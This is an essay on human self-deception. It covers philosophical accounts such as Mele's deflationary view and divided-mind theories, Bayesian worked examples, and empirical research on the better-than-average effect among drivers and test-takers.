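# Self-deception: why people keep flattering beliefs about themselves, and whether they should

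## What self-deception is

Self-deception is forming or keeping a false or unwarranted belief because of a wish or an emotion, despite having evidence against it. People hold such beliefs about themselves, their health, their marriages and their children. Philosophers used to discuss self-deception mainly as a moral failing. More recently they have argued about how it is possible, while psychologists and economists have looked for it in experiments and surveys.

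The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) describes an everyday case. Ellen says she is doing well in her biology class. She never looks at her quiz and test results, saying she doesn't need to because she is sure she got everything right. Her grades are poor, and when the teacher wants to discuss them after class, Ellen hurries away. She also ignores an email from the teacher with the subject line "your class performance". She appears calm and confident, but she feels a flash of dread at the prospect of seeing her results or talking to the teacher.

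Ellen fits the encyclopedia's minimal definition of self-deception: because of some motive or emotion, a person seems to acquire and keep a false belief despite evidence against it, and she may also act in ways that suggest some awareness of the truth. Almost everything else is disputed, including whether Ellen knows that she is failing and whether she intends to mislead herself. Answering yes to either question can lead to paradox, because it is hard to see how one person could believe a thing and its opposite at once, or fall for her own trick.

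The theories agree on more than this suggests. In *Self-Deception*, Van Leeuwen (2013) identifies some common ground, and the most useful part is that the belief falls short of the person's own usual standards. In his example, a businesswoman takes out a loan because she believes that profits will come soon, although she has seen her balance sheets and heard her customers complain. She is intelligent enough to read these signs. By her usual standards they should lead her to expect failure, and presumably they would if the business belonged to somebody else.

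In *Self-Deception and Delusions*, the philosopher Mele (2006) proposes an "impartial observer test" for whether a belief falls short in this way. People of similar education and intelligence to Ellen, but with no stake in the answer, receive the information that was readily available to her and think about it at least as hard as she did. If those who conclude that she is doing badly clearly outnumber those who conclude that she is doing well, her belief shows the kind of bias that self-deception involves. The test depends on the observers' impartiality, so Ellen's parents would be poor judges because they probably share her wish.

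Mele (2012) points out in *When Are We Self-Deceived?* that someone can acquire a belief faultlessly and enter self-deception later by persisting in it. Ellen, for example, might have done well for the first month and formed her opinion then, on good grounds. Mele reserves the phrase "self-deceived in believing" for false beliefs, but he treats this as a point about the word "deceived". A biased reading of the evidence can lead to a true belief by luck, but that doesn't make the reasoning any better.

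### Error, lies, wishes and ignorance

Self-deception has a motive, whereas many false beliefs have nothing to do with what anyone wants. A person who adds up a column of figures wrongly has made an honest error, which checking the sum will normally correct. Observers cannot see a motive directly, but an experiment can reveal it by giving the same evidence to people with different stakes in what it shows.

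Mele (2000), in *Self-Deception Unmasked*, describes a study of this sort by the psychologist Ziva Kunda. Seventy-five women and eighty-six men, all undergraduates, read an article alleging that caffeine put women at risk of fibrocystic disease, and that the disease in its advanced stages was linked to breast cancer. They then rated on a six-point scale how convinced they were. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were significantly less convinced than women who consumed little. Among the men, whom the article did not threaten, the gap was much smaller and in the opposite direction. Plain misreading would not be concentrated in this way among the readers with most to lose. When the reported hazards were modest, the heavy consumers were no more sceptical than the light ones. This makes it less likely, though still possible, that the women doubted the original article because they had drunk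 coffee for years and stayed healthy, which would be some evidence against it. What Kunda found is usually called motivated reasoning, which means gathering or weighing evidence in a way shaped by what one wants to be true.

A liar and a self-deceived person can say the same thing, but they differ in what they believe. Van Leeuwen imagines a politician, Jeff, who tells voters that his opponent's measures will damage public schools, when in fact they are likely to help. If Jeff knows this, he is lying. If his campaign manager has just handed him a credible but false report, someone else has misled him. If he has talked himself into the claim because he wanted something to attack his opponent with, he is self-deceived. Moral philosophers disagree about how much blame he deserves in that last case.

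Wishful thinking is closer to self-deception. Suppose it is the first week of term and Ellen, who has had no marks yet, believes she will do well simply because she would like to. Baghramian and Nicholson, in *The Puzzle of Self-Deception*, say that a wishful thinker's belief lacks supporting evidence, while a self-deceiver's belief goes against the evidence. The boundary is soft, because Ellen's optimism could turn into self-deception over the following months without the belief itself changing, if bad marks accumulate and she still believes she will do well.

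Self-deception is hardest to distinguish from willful ignorance, which means choosing not to learn something because the answer might be unwelcome. In *Willful Ignorance and Self-Deception*, Lynch describes Burke, who develops symptoms that could come from a harmless condition or from an incurable and mostly fatal disease. Burke avoids the doctor because, if he has the disease, he would rather not know. Lynch argues that Burke is not self-deceived, because he suspects that he may be seriously ill, as his evidence suggests. Burke also knows that he is avoiding the answer and could cheerfully admit it. Lynch thinks nobody could be so fully aware of a self-deception without dispelling it.

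Ellen also avoids evidence, but unlike Burke, who doesn't claim to know that he is well, she insists that she missed nothing, even though she sat the quizzes herself and watched her teacher pursue her. If she said "I'd rather not find out" instead, she would be willfully ignorant, like Burke. Some cases fall in between. Mele describes a campaign worker, Betty, who has heard rumours that her candidate is sexist and hopes they are false. She searches his voting record for signs in his favour and asks her own colleagues about him, and so misses obvious evidence against him. Even if everything she has collected favours the candidate, Mele counts her as self-deceived because her hope has steered the search. The rumours give her some evidence against him, so she only just fits the definition at the start of this section.

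Van Leeuwen also distinguishes self-deception from a general tendency to think too well of oneself. That tendency isn't driven by a specific desire and brings none of Ellen's unease. Because the distinction is hard to apply to real people, it helps to have a neutral term, "flattering self-belief", for any belief about oneself that is more favourable than one's evidence supports. Self-deception can produce such a belief, but so can honest error.

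### Straight and twisted self-deception

In all these examples the person believes what she would like to be true. Mele calls this "straight" self-deception. He contrasts it with a "twisted" kind, in which people believe something they want to be false. His standard example is an insecure, jealous husband who wants his wife to be faithful and concludes on flimsy evidence that she is having an affair.

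Twisted cases are hard to explain if people simply believe what they wish. Mele favours an explanation based on which mistake a person would mind more. A husband who dreads being made a fool of may find it worse to trust his wife wrongly than to suspect her wrongly, and so need less evidence to convince him of an affair than of her fidelity. The philosopher Dana Nelkin proposes that a person can want to hold a belief without wanting it to be true. In the encyclopedia's example, a person might want to believe that she has left the stove on because the belief will make her go back and check.

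People can also be too hard on themselves. In *Mindful Economics*, Bénabou and Tirole (2016) mention the successful student who tells himself that his past exams were easy so that he will work harder for the next one. The cases that follow, though, concern straight self-deception about oneself, in which people believe they are more capable, kinder or more honest than their evidence supports.

### Degrees of belief

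Ellen can be more or less confident that she is doing well, and we can write her confidence as a probability between 0 and 1. If she is 80% confident, she gives the claim a probability of 0.8. Her prior is the probability she gives the claim before receiving a piece of evidence, and her posterior is the probability she gives it afterwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* sets out the standard rule that her posterior should equal the probability she previously gave the claim on the supposition that the evidence would turn up.

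Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose Ellen's prior for "I am doing well" is 0.8. Suppose also that her teacher sends the email about class performance to one in ten of the students who are doing well and to six in ten of those who are doing badly. Now picture a hundred students in Ellen's position. Eighty are doing well, and eight of them get the email. Twenty are doing badly, and twelve of them get it. Of the twenty students with an email, only eight are doing well, so Ellen's posterior should be 8/20:

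(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.4

If Ellen's confidence that she is doing well drops only to 0.76, it has moved in the right direction but much too little. Mele suggests that readers who prefer to think in degrees of belief should take "believes" to mean a probability above 0.5. On that reading, Ellen still believes she is doing well, even though her evidence now makes it more likely that she is not.

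A student who began at 0.95 and, unlike Ellen, gave the email its full weight would also end at 0.76. Whether she is overconfident depends on whether she had good grounds for the 0.95. This problem affects a good deal of the research on flattering beliefs, because researchers who measure only how highly people rate themselves can't distinguish her from Ellen. To do that, they need to know what each person believed beforehand and what she has learned since.

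Thinking of belief in degrees also broadens the definition of self-deception. Lynch argues, in *On the "Tension" Inherent in Self-Deception*, that the mark of self-deceivers is an unwarranted degree of conviction, which need not amount to outright belief. A man who merely suspects he is a bad driver, when his evidence ought to make him certain, would be deceiving himself if his wishes account for the gap. Chan and Rowbottom (2019), in *Self-deception and shifting degrees of belief*, add that the degree may be highly unstable. In their example, a husband's confidence in his wife's fidelity drops sharply when he meets threatening evidence. His distress then turns his attention to signs of her love, and his confidence rises back above what the evidence warrants. Ellen's dread and calm might likewise be different levels of confidence at different moments, in which case we need not suppose that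 she secretly knows the truth all along.

### What the belief is good for, and how it lasts

Bénabou and Tirole separate two questions that are easy to confuse, under the headings "Why?" and "How?". The first is what Ellen gets out of believing that she is doing well. The second is how she keeps believing it while bad news keeps arriving.

Their answer to the first question starts from standard economic theory, in which information can never make a person worse off because she can always ignore it. This no longer holds once she cares about her beliefs for their own sake. Thinking oneself clever or good is pleasant, and news can take that pleasure away. Confidence may also be useful. People who expect to succeed are more willing to begin a long project and stick with it, which helps anyone who tends to give up too soon. And a person who is convinced of her own talent or honesty may find it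 easier to convince others. But acting on a mistaken belief can do harm. In Van Leeuwen's example, a parent wrongly believes that his son is good at maths and so never hires the tutor the boy needs, just as Ellen will not ask for help with biology.

Having a motive to believe something is not enough to make you believe it. Van Leeuwen remarks that you cannot deceive yourself into believing your brown eyes are blue, but you can deceive yourself into believing you are erudite. "Erudite" is vague, so someone who does badly on a history test can decide that erudition doesn't require much history. Vague evidence also makes self-deception easier. A man who gets drunk most nights may treat the sober nights as the pattern and the drunken ones as exceptions.

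Bénabou and Tirole sort such manoeuvres into three groups. Strategic ignorance means avoiding sources that may hold bad news, as Ellen does with her email. They count this as a technique of self-deception, while Lynch distinguishes willful ignorance from self-deception. The two positions are compatible, because a person can protect a belief she already holds by avoiding a test of it. Reality denial means failing to update properly on bad news one has already received, as when Ellen's confidence stops at 0.76. In self-signalling, people produce the evidence themselves. For example, someone with worrying symptoms pushes himself through a strenuous activity and takes his success as proof that nothing is wrong. Ellen could do something similar by offering to tutor a classmate.

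Evidence about how a flattering belief lasts does not settle whether the person gains from it, or vice versa. An experiment might show that people discount bad news about their intelligence without showing that they are any happier or more successful for it. People can also gain from a belief without aiming to. Mele imagines a twelve-year-old, Beth, whose father has died and who lingers over photographs of him playing with her. She turns away from the ones that show him with her brothers, whose company he in fact preferred, and in time she comes to believe that he loved her most. The belief may well comfort her, but she was never trying to acquire it and looked at those pictures because they were pleasant to look at.

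## Drivers who rate themselves above average

The best-known evidence that people think too well of themselves comes from a short questionnaire about driving. Svenson (1981), in *Are We All Less Risky and More Skillful Than Our Fellow Drivers?*, asked students in Sweden and the United States to compare themselves with the other participants. Some rated how safely they drove and others rated their skill, choosing one of ten bands from the worst tenth of the group to the best. Among the 80 Swedes, 77% of those who rated their safety and 69% of those who rated their skill put themselves in the top half. Among the 81 Americans, the figures were 88% and 93%.

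These samples are small, but the result holds up. Koppel, Andersson and colleagues (2023), in *We are all less risky and more skillful than our fellow drivers*, asked 1,203 American drivers nearly the same questions, with other drivers in their state as the comparison. Over 90% thought they were safer than the median driver, and 91% thought they were more skilful. When the scale included an option for exactly average, 15% chose it for skill, and the share who rated themselves above average fell to 78%.

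Although at most half of a group can be above its median, whether many of these drivers were flattering themselves depends on what evidence each driver had, and nobody had asked them about it.

### The size of the effect

Psychologists call this pattern the better-than-average effect: most people rate themselves above the average or median on a desirable trait. Zell, Strickhouser and colleagues (2019), in *The Better-Than-Average Effect in Comparative Self-Evaluation*, pooled 124 articles covering 291 samples and about 965,000 people. They measured the gap between how people rate themselves and how they rate the average person, and divided it by the standard deviation, which reflects how much the answers vary from person to person. The result was 0.78, which is large for social psychology. If the answers follow a bell curve, it means that about 78% of people rate themselves above average.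 (It is a coincidence that the two numbers match.)

The effect is stronger for personality traits such as kindness (0.89) than for abilities such as mathematics (0.51). An old survey of about a million American students taking the SAT, a university entrance test, found a similar pattern, with 60% rating themselves above average in athletic ability, 70% in leadership and 85% in getting along with others. In studies that compared Western and East Asian participants directly, the effect was larger for Western participants (0.98) than for East Asian participants (0.40), but the gap disappeared for traits such as loyalty and cooperativeness.

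The effect reverses for hard abilities. Most people think they are worse than average at juggling, for instance. In seven samples that covered both easy and hard abilities, people rated themselves well above average on the easy ones (1.10) and below average on the hard ones (−0.52).

Journals may prefer to publish striking results, which would inflate these figures. Most of the corrections Zell and colleagues tried made little difference, but the harshest reduced the overall effect to 0.50 and the effect for abilities to 0.09. I therefore trust the result for personality traits more than the one for abilities.

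People also seem to believe their own high ratings. Those who think they are above average will bet money on it, and people still overrate themselves when they are paid to be accurate.

### How most drivers can be right

The economists Benoît and Dubra accept figures like Svenson's but deny that they show any mistake (*Overconfidence?*, 2007). Suppose that a third of drivers are highly skilled and never cause an accident, a third are moderately skilled and have a 2/5 chance of causing one in a given year, and a third are poor drivers with a 4/5 chance. Everyone knows these numbers, but nobody knows which third he belongs to, so at the start each driver rightly considers himself average.

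Now everyone drives for a year. Picture fifteen drivers, five of each kind. On average, all five highly skilled drivers avoid an accident, along with three of the moderate drivers and one of the poor ones. That is nine out of fifteen, or 3/5 of all drivers. A driver with a clean record can work out that he is one of these nine, and five of the nine are highly skilled, so he should put 5/9 on being in the top third. Bayes' rule gives the same answer:

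(1/3 × 1) / (1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 3/5 + 1/3 × 1/5) = 5/9

This driver has only a 1/9 chance of being in the bottom third, and his expected accident risk is 2/9, against 2/5 for the whole population. "Better than most" is therefore a sensible answer if someone asks how he compares with other drivers. The 60% of drivers who give that answer have not reasoned badly.

The survey records the same answer from a driver who is 5/9 sure of being in the top third and a driver who is certain of it. The drivers' full beliefs are consistent. Nine drivers give themselves a 5/9 chance of being in the top third and the six who had accidents give themselves no chance, so the average is exactly 1/3, as it should be.

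The argument depends on people being unsure how good they are, because if everyone knew exactly how skilled they were, no more than half could rationally claim to be above the median. The assumption is plausible. Zell and Krizan (2014), as summarised by Zell and colleagues, combined 22 meta-analyses and found an average correlation of 0.29 between people's ratings of their own abilities and objective measures such as test scores, so self-ratings account for only about 8% of the variation in performance. But a correlation cannot show whether people rate themselves too high or too low, or whether they realise how little they know about their own abilities.

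### What the theorem rules out

Benoît and Dubra prove that any share of a population short of 100% can rationally believe that it is probably above the median. There is a limit, however, on how many people can be how confident of being how near the top. If a fraction x of people each give themselves at least a probability q of being in the top fraction y, where q is larger than y, then their beliefs can be rational only if

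q × x ≤ y

*Does the Better-Than-Average Effect Show That People Are Overconfident?* (Benoît, Dubra and Moore, 2009) illustrates this with ten people about to take a maths test. If seven of them each think they have at least an even chance of coming in the top three, their chances add up to at least three and a half people in three places, which is impossible. But six of them could reasonably think so, for example if a chat before the test reveals that six have advanced degrees in mathematics and the other four stopped at school.

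We can apply this to Svenson's drivers if we assume that "I am in the top fifth" means "I have at least an even chance of being in the top fifth". At most 40% of people can rationally say that. The Swedish answers stay within this limit and the similar limits for other rankings. But 46% of the Americans who rated their skill put themselves in the top fifth, as did at least half of those who rated their safety. The excess on skill is therefore 6 percentage points, rather than the 26 we would get by comparing 46% with 20%.

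Even this depends on what the drivers meant. Someone who thinks she is probably excellent but might be terrible could report either her most likely position or her expected skill, which is lower. Benoît and Dubra show that if people report expected skill, any pattern of rankings is compatible with rationality. They conclude only that surveys of this sort cannot settle whether people judge themselves accurately.

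### Experiments that could settle it

To do better, researchers need to know how people performed and, ideally, how confident they were. *Overconfidence is a Social Signaling Bias* (Burks, Carpenter and colleagues, 2010) reports on 1,063 trainee truck drivers in the American Midwest, who took a numeracy test and, in nearly all cases, an IQ test. The trainees sat the tests in groups of twenty to thirty, alongside people they had known for over a week, and earned $2 for correctly guessing which fifth of the group their score fell in.

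Well over 60% put themselves in the top two fifths, which could be rational for the reasons above. But if people weigh their evidence properly and name their most likely position, those who belong in the middle fifth should be at least as likely to choose it as anyone else. In the numeracy test, only 18% of the middle fifth placed themselves there, compared with 40% of the bottom fifth. In the study's simulations, a rational population fit the predicted pattern this badly in about one in a thousand samples for the numeracy test and one in two hundred for the IQ test.

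Burks and colleagues point out that the trainees might have weighed their evidence badly or not told the truth, so their inflated ratings need not be self-deception. They found that 55% of the more socially dominant trainees claimed to be in the top fifth on the IQ test, against 33% of the less dominant, although only a fifth of each group was. This suggests that some trainees exaggerated to impress others, and any who did so knowingly were lying. The more confident trainees were also keener to learn their results, unlike Ellen with her quizzes.

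Benoît, Dubra and Moore tested 129 people recruited through Carnegie Mellon University who were about to take an easy quiz of logic and maths puzzles. Participants could try to win $10 by scoring in the top half or by drawing a poker chip from a bag, which gave them a 50% chance, and 74% bet on themselves. Over a fifth of that group switched to the bag when it offered a 60% chance, so many of them were not very sure of being above average. In another choice, 52% preferred betting on finishing in the top 30% to taking a 50% chance, and the theorem allows up to 60% to do so. From these results, Benoît and colleagues at first reported no evidence of overconfidence.

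The bets did show overconfidence once Benoît, Dubra and Moore (2013) compared them with the scores in *Does the Better-Than-Average Effect Show That People Are Overconfident?*. If the bets had been rational, at least half of the people who bet on finishing in the top 30% would have finished there, but only 33% did. In a second experiment, 74 students stated their probability of finishing in the top half. Their answers averaged 67%, when a rational group's would average 50%, or at most 52% given how the students had to round them. Students who got all five practice questions right gave themselves a 71% chance, and 71% succeeded. Those who got three or four right gave themselves almost the same chance, but only around 40% succeeded.

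There are reasons for caution. People may enjoy betting on themselves, and in the second experiment a student who overstated her chances by 30 points lost less than 54 cents on average. Both quizzes were also easy, and two earlier experiments that met Benoît and colleagues' standards found no overconfidence. Benoît and colleagues think their results point towards real overconfidence, but that it's still unclear how large or common it is. That seems right to me.

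### Explanations without vanity

Even if the excess is real, it could come from something other than a wish to think well of oneself. In *Error and Bias in Comparative Judgment*, the psychologists Moore and Small start from the fact that people usually know more about themselves than about others. If you get every question right on a test, you can be fairly sure that some other people made mistakes, so you should guess that you are above average. If you get every question wrong, you should guess that you are below it. This explains why people usually rate themselves above average and also why they rate themselves below average on hard tasks, which is hard to explain by vanity alone. Moore and Small also found that both effects shrink when people get better information about how others performed.

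They note that people overestimate their own scores most on hard tasks, even while thinking they did worse than others. A student might believe she got four questions right when she got two, and suppose that everyone else got five. A survey asking whether she did better than average would miss her inflated view of herself.

Drivers may also rate themselves above average because they define good driving differently. Zell and colleagues cite work by Dunning and colleagues (1989) showing that the effect is larger for abstract traits, which people can define in their own way. If one driver thinks good driving is mostly patience and another thinks it is mostly quick reactions, both can be above average by their own standards. Whether this involves a motive to flatter oneself depends on where the standards came from. A woman who has always valued patience will probably drive patiently, so she can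 rate herself highly without vanity. A man who decides after scraping the car that parking doesn't count is more likely to be protecting his opinion of himself.

The word "average" is also ambiguous. Kim, Kwon and Chiu (2017) argue in *The Better-Than-Average Effect Is Observed Because “Average” Is Often Construed...* that people often take it to mean someone in the lower half. This can't explain Svenson's results, because his drivers chose their position in the group instead of comparing themselves with an "average" driver. People rate even randomly chosen strangers above average, so part of the effect may have nothing to do with how they see themselves. But that can't explain all of it, because people also rate themselves above specific individuals.

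### What a motive adds

The most direct evidence for a motive is an experiment by Brown (2012), which Zell and colleagues describe. People given bad feedback about their intelligence showed a larger better-than-average effect than people given none. Bad feedback is no reason to think better of yourself, so they seem to have been trying to restore their self-esteem. In another study, researchers gave the "average person" a score that participants had earlier chosen for themselves, and participants still rated themselves higher. Better information about oneself does not easily explain that result.

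The effect is also larger for traits that people consider important, and *On being better than average in values* lists moral traits among those with the strongest effect. I find the moral evidence weaker than it first appears. Honesty is vague and hard to observe in other people, and most people tell the truth most of the time, so Moore and Small would predict a large effect for honesty without any vanity. Better evidence that people have an inflated moral self-image is that more of them say they would do the right thing in a given situation than do it when they face it, though they may just be bad at imagining the temptation.

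Other evidence goes against a motive. In their first experiment, Benoît and colleagues told some participants that the quiz was an intelligence test, and that intelligent people earn more and live longer. If wanting to be clever makes people think they are clever, this group should have bet on themselves more often. They didn't, although their scores were lower. Zell and colleagues add that some apparent evidence for vanity, including Brown's result, might instead reflect a different motive, the wish to confirm what one already believes about oneself.

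Nobody knows what share of the better-than-average effect is self-deception, and the 78% or 93% in a survey doesn't measure it. We first have to subtract everything that people could rationally believe, which for Svenson's Swedish drivers may be the whole effect. In the second quiz experiment, that leaves about 17 percentage points of excess confidence, some of which could be honest error, misunderstanding of the quiz or a taste for betting on oneself. Only the rest could be self-deception. My guess is that it is a minority of the effect for abilities that people can easily check, and a larger part for vague traits that they care about, especially when someone has just given them bad news.

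## The rejected article: how self-deception is possible

*Real self-deception* (Mele, 1997) describes Don, an academic whose article a journal has just rejected. Don hopes that the journal made a mistake. He reads the comments from the referees, the specialists who assessed his article, and decides that they misunderstood a crucial but complex point, so their objections do not justify the rejection. In fact, their criticisms are entirely correct. A few weeks later, Don rereads the article and the comments more impartially and sees that the journal was right.

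Most people would say Don deceived himself and would see nothing mysterious in it. But if Don did to himself what a liar does to someone else, his story seems impossible.

### Two paradoxes

Suppose that Don's friend Clara has read the article and believes that the rejection was fair. To spare his feelings, she tells him that the referees missed the point, intending him to believe that the rejection was unfair, and he does. If all deception works like this, then to deceive himself, Don must believe that the rejection was fair and intentionally get himself to believe that it was unfair.

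The static paradox is about what Don would have to believe:

1. A deceiver believes the truth, so Don believes that the rejection was fair.
2. The victim believes the falsehood, so Don believes that the rejection was unfair.
3. Deceiver and victim are the same person, so Don believes both things at the same time.
4. Nobody can believe a thing and its opposite at the same time.

The last two steps are weaker than they look. Don might start out believing that the rejection was fair and lose that belief as he comes to believe it was unfair. As for step 4, Baghramian and Nicholson point out that it would be contradictory to say that Don believes something and does not believe it. To say that he believes it and also believes its opposite is only very odd. People don't always combine their beliefs, so Don could in principle hold both without thinking that the rejection was both fair and unfair.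 But it is hard to see how he could keep them separate while reading a letter that bears on both.

The dynamic paradox is about how Don could get into this state. If deception is always intentional, and people always know what they are doing intentionally, then Don knows that he is trying to make himself believe something false. That knowledge should make the attempt fail, just as Clara would fail if she first told him that she was about to say something untrue to cheer him up. But if Don has no plan, it is unclear how he arrives at exactly the belief he was hoping for.

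A few philosophers conclude that nobody really deceives himself. According to Baghramian and Nicholson, Mary Haight suggested that supposed self-deceivers are deceiving other people. On that view, Don knows the referees are right and is pretending to his colleagues that he disagrees. This may be true of some rejected authors, but if it were true of Don, he would have had nothing to discover when he reread the comments. Other philosophers accept that he deceived himself and look for a mistake in the arguments that self-deception is impossible.

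### Forgetting the plan

Roy Sorensen and José Luis Bermúdez hold intentionalist accounts, on which self-deceivers intend to bring about their belief. They avoid the paradoxes by spreading the deception over time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the idea with an official who has been doing something illegal. She destroys the records and creates false diary entries and emails, knowing that she will probably forget doing so over the next few months. When investigators look into it a year later, she has forgotten, so she consults the false evidence and sincerely believes that she was not involved. She never believes at the same time that she was involved and that she was not, and by the time her plan works she no longer remembers it.

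Sometimes the deceiver need not forget the plan. An atheist might set out to believe in God because belief seems the best bet in case God exists. Years later she believes, remembers her plan perfectly well, and thinks God's grace led her to the truth by a misguided route. Bermúdez similarly argues, in a commentary published with Mele's article, that a person can remember setting out to acquire a belief and still think the evidence proved so overwhelming that he would have come to believe it anyway. Bermúdez adds that the person need not have intended to deceive himself, since he may simply have wanted to hold the belief whether or not it was true.

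Don could do something like this by writing in his diary that the referees were careless, knowing it to be false, and taking comfort from the entry next year. Mele describes a similar character, Ike, a forgetful prankster who writes in his diary that he was particularly brilliant in class that day. Weeks later he reads the entry and believes it. Mele grants that Ike deceives himself on purpose but thinks this is far from what ordinary self-deceivers do. The philosopher Robert Audi, another commentator, wouldn't call it self-deception, because Ike may end up in the same position as anyone misled by a false document.

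Sorensen argues that self-deception is a long, scattered event, and that it looks paradoxical only when we mistake one part for the whole. This explains the official's case, but it is hard to apply to Don, who doesn't have months in which to forget anything. In the encyclopedia's version of his story, a philosopher deceives herself about the quality of her article while reading accurate criticisms of it.

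### Dividing the mind

If the deceiver and the victim have to exist at the same time, perhaps they are different parts of Don. Amélie Rorty thought of a person as many selves, some of which can have their own beliefs and intentions. David Pears proposed a separate centre of agency within the mind. Donald Davidson proposed only a boundary that keeps certain beliefs apart.

Baghramian and Nicholson set out Davidson's account in three steps, which apply to Don as follows. First, his evidence leads him to believe that the rejection was probably fair. Second, this painful thought gives him a motive to make himself believe the opposite, and he acts on it. Third, the painful thought remains, because it sustains the comforting belief. Don avoids open contradiction because the painful thought is on the other side of the boundary, along with the rule that he should believe whatever his total evidence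 supports.

Critics object that a part of Don could deceive the rest only if it had sophisticated abilities. Van Leeuwen says it would need the goal of deceiving, a belief in the truth, a way of passing information to the main part of the mind, and knowledge of what the main part already knows. This sounds like a second person inside Don. Mark Johnston complained that, taken literally, Davidson's view makes the self-deceiver a victim of something like multiple personality. The view also risks a regress, because if one of these inner persons could deceive itself, we would have to divide it in turn.

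Davidson can answer that he never proposed inner persons. Bermúdez adds that we have reason to think people's beliefs are partly insulated from one another, because nobody can search his whole memory every time he draws a conclusion. Somebody who knows that the library is closed on Mondays may still set off for it on a Monday. But Baghramian and Nicholson notice that this modest division makes the dynamic paradox harder to solve, because a boundary between two beliefs can't carry out a plan without Don's knowledge, as an inner agent could. The library example also works only because the forgotten fact doesn't come to mind, whereas Don has the referees' arguments in front of him.

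### Bias without a plan

Mele rejects the comparison with lying that produced both paradoxes. Deceiving someone can simply mean causing him to believe something false. Mele once told his son that the boy's keys were on the desk because he mistakenly thought they were. In this sense he deceived his son, though he did not intend to and did not know the truth himself. Mele thinks self-deception is usually like this, except that a wish leads to the mistake. Philosophers call his view deflationary because it explains self-deception by biased thinking, without an intention to deceive or a hidden true belief.

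He starts with biases that occur even when people don't want a particular conclusion to be true. People notice and remember vivid information better than dull information. They judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, so they may think more English words begin with "r" than have "r" as their third letter. When they test an idea, they look for evidence that confirms it more often than evidence against it, even if they have no stake in the answer.

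A wish can trigger these biases. Don's hope brings to mind the idea that the referees misunderstood him. He tests it by looking for signs of misunderstanding, and in a report on a complicated argument he can probably find some. These signs then stand out and are easy for him to recall. He could honestly say throughout that he was checking whether the objections were sound. Mele calls Don's error "negative misinterpretation", because Don fails to see that some evidence counts against his view, though he would easily have seen it had he not cared. A wish can also lead someone to read unfavourable evidence as support. Mele's character Sid is in love with a classmate, Roz, who refuses to go out with him and reminds him that she has a boyfriend. Sid concludes that she is playing hard to get.

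On this account, neither paradox arises. Don doesn't believe that the rejection was fair until he rereads the comments, so he never holds two opposite beliefs at once. He also has no plan to deceive himself that he could see through, because his biases mislead him without one.

Mele originally gave four conditions that are together enough for a person to enter self-deception in acquiring a belief:

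1. The belief is false.
2. The person treats relevant, or seemingly relevant, information in a way that some motive biases.
3. This biased treatment causes the belief in the normal way, and not by a fluke.
4. The information the person has supports the opposite belief more strongly.

In response to critics, Mele later offered a stricter list with two more:

5. The person consciously believes that there is a significant chance that the belief is false.
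6. The person reaches the belief by reflective, critical reasoning, and is wrong to think that this reasoning was properly directed.

Mele presents these six conditions as sufficient, but does not claim that every self-deceiver meets them all. Betty, the campaign worker, may fail the fourth because her search was so one-sided.

A case in Audi's commentary tests the third condition. A man wants to believe that mechanical failure caused a plane crash, so he looks for people who think so too. He comes across Eva, who instead persuades him with a good argument that it was a bomb. Mechanical failure was the true cause, and his evidence as a whole still pointed to it. His wish led him to a false belief, but he hardly seems self-deceived. Mele could say that the third condition excludes this sort of fluke, though he admits that it is hard to say exactly what the normal way is.

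The sixth condition excludes Dion Scott-Kakures's example of a hungry cat who mistakes some noise for the sound of food falling into her bowl and comes running. Her hunger may bias what she hears, but she does no reasoning that she could be wrong about. The condition also excludes people who admit that they ignore evidence to protect a belief they cherish. Like Burke, they are willfully ignorant.

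### Replacing the belief

On Mele's account, Don believes that the rejection was unfair, without also believing that it was fair. Other philosophers think that self-deceivers know the truth at some level. On their accounts, Don believes that the rejection was fair, and he also has something that he and others easily mistake for the belief that it was unfair.

Tamar Gendler suggests that self-deception is a kind of pretense. Don imagines that the referees blundered, and the fantasy is absorbing enough to feel like a belief and to guide much of what he says and does. This would explain why good criticism makes so little impression on him, since a daydream, unlike a belief, doesn't have to respond to evidence. It would also remove the dynamic paradox, because people can pretend on purpose and know that they are doing it.

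Eric Funkhouser and Jordi Fernández think that Don is wrong about his own mind. He believes that the rejection was fair, but he believes that he believes it was unfair. These two beliefs don't contradict each other, because the first is about the rejection and the second is about Don. When a colleague asks what he thinks, he relies on the second belief and sincerely says that the referees were wrong. His real belief about the rejection shows in his behaviour, for instance if he changes the subject whenever the article comes up.

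Van Leeuwen points out that accounts of this kind have trouble explaining people who act on what they say. The businesswoman who took out a loan did more than talk or daydream. If Don sends the same article to another journal without changing a word, he too is behaving like someone who thinks it is good. Gendler can reply that pretense often guides action, but the more of Don's behaviour it guides, the less it differs from belief.

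Philosophers also disagree about who counts as self-deceived. Lynch says that people who believe the truth and only pretend otherwise hardly seem deceived. Funkhouser and Gendler answer that someone who single-mindedly believes the falsehood is deluded rather than self-deceived. As Mele tells the story, Don fits the deflationary account better, because nothing he does suggests that he knows the truth. But suppose he told everyone that the referees were fools while quietly abandoning the article and the whole line of research. Funkhouser's description would then be more natural.

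### Why desire biases some beliefs and not others

Before he submitted the article, Don wanted to believe that it was ready, because he had a backlog of work. Mele supposes that this wish was as strong as his later wish to believe that the journal was wrong. His evidence was also about as good in each case. Yet he didn't persuade himself that the article was ready, and he spent another week looking for new objections and clarifying his prose. If a wish is enough to bias Don's thinking, it is puzzling that only the later wish did so.

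Bermúdez calls this the selectivity problem. A bias such as overrating what comes easily to mind affects people's thinking on any subject, but people deceive themselves in some cases and not in others where the desire is just as strong. He concludes that Don must have intended to acquire the belief in one case and not in the other.

Mele first replies that the same question applies to the intention. Something must explain why Don formed it after the rejection and not before, and whatever that was might have biased his reading directly, without any intention.

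Mele's second reply, which he also gave for the jealous husband, is that it depends on which mistake a person would mind more. The idea draws on work by the psychologists James Friedrich, Yaacov Trope and Akiva Liberman. Mele explains that people stop testing an idea and accept it once they are confident enough, and that the worse it would be to accept the idea wrongly, the more confidence they need.

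Some invented numbers illustrate how this would work. While he is revising, Don dreads sending out a flawed article, so he will not believe that it is ready until he is 90% confident. After the rejection, wrongly blaming himself would hurt at once, while wrongly blaming the referees would do him little immediate harm, so he needs to be only 60% confident that they are at fault. If he is 70% confident both times, he will keep revising before he submits and dismiss the referees after the rejection.

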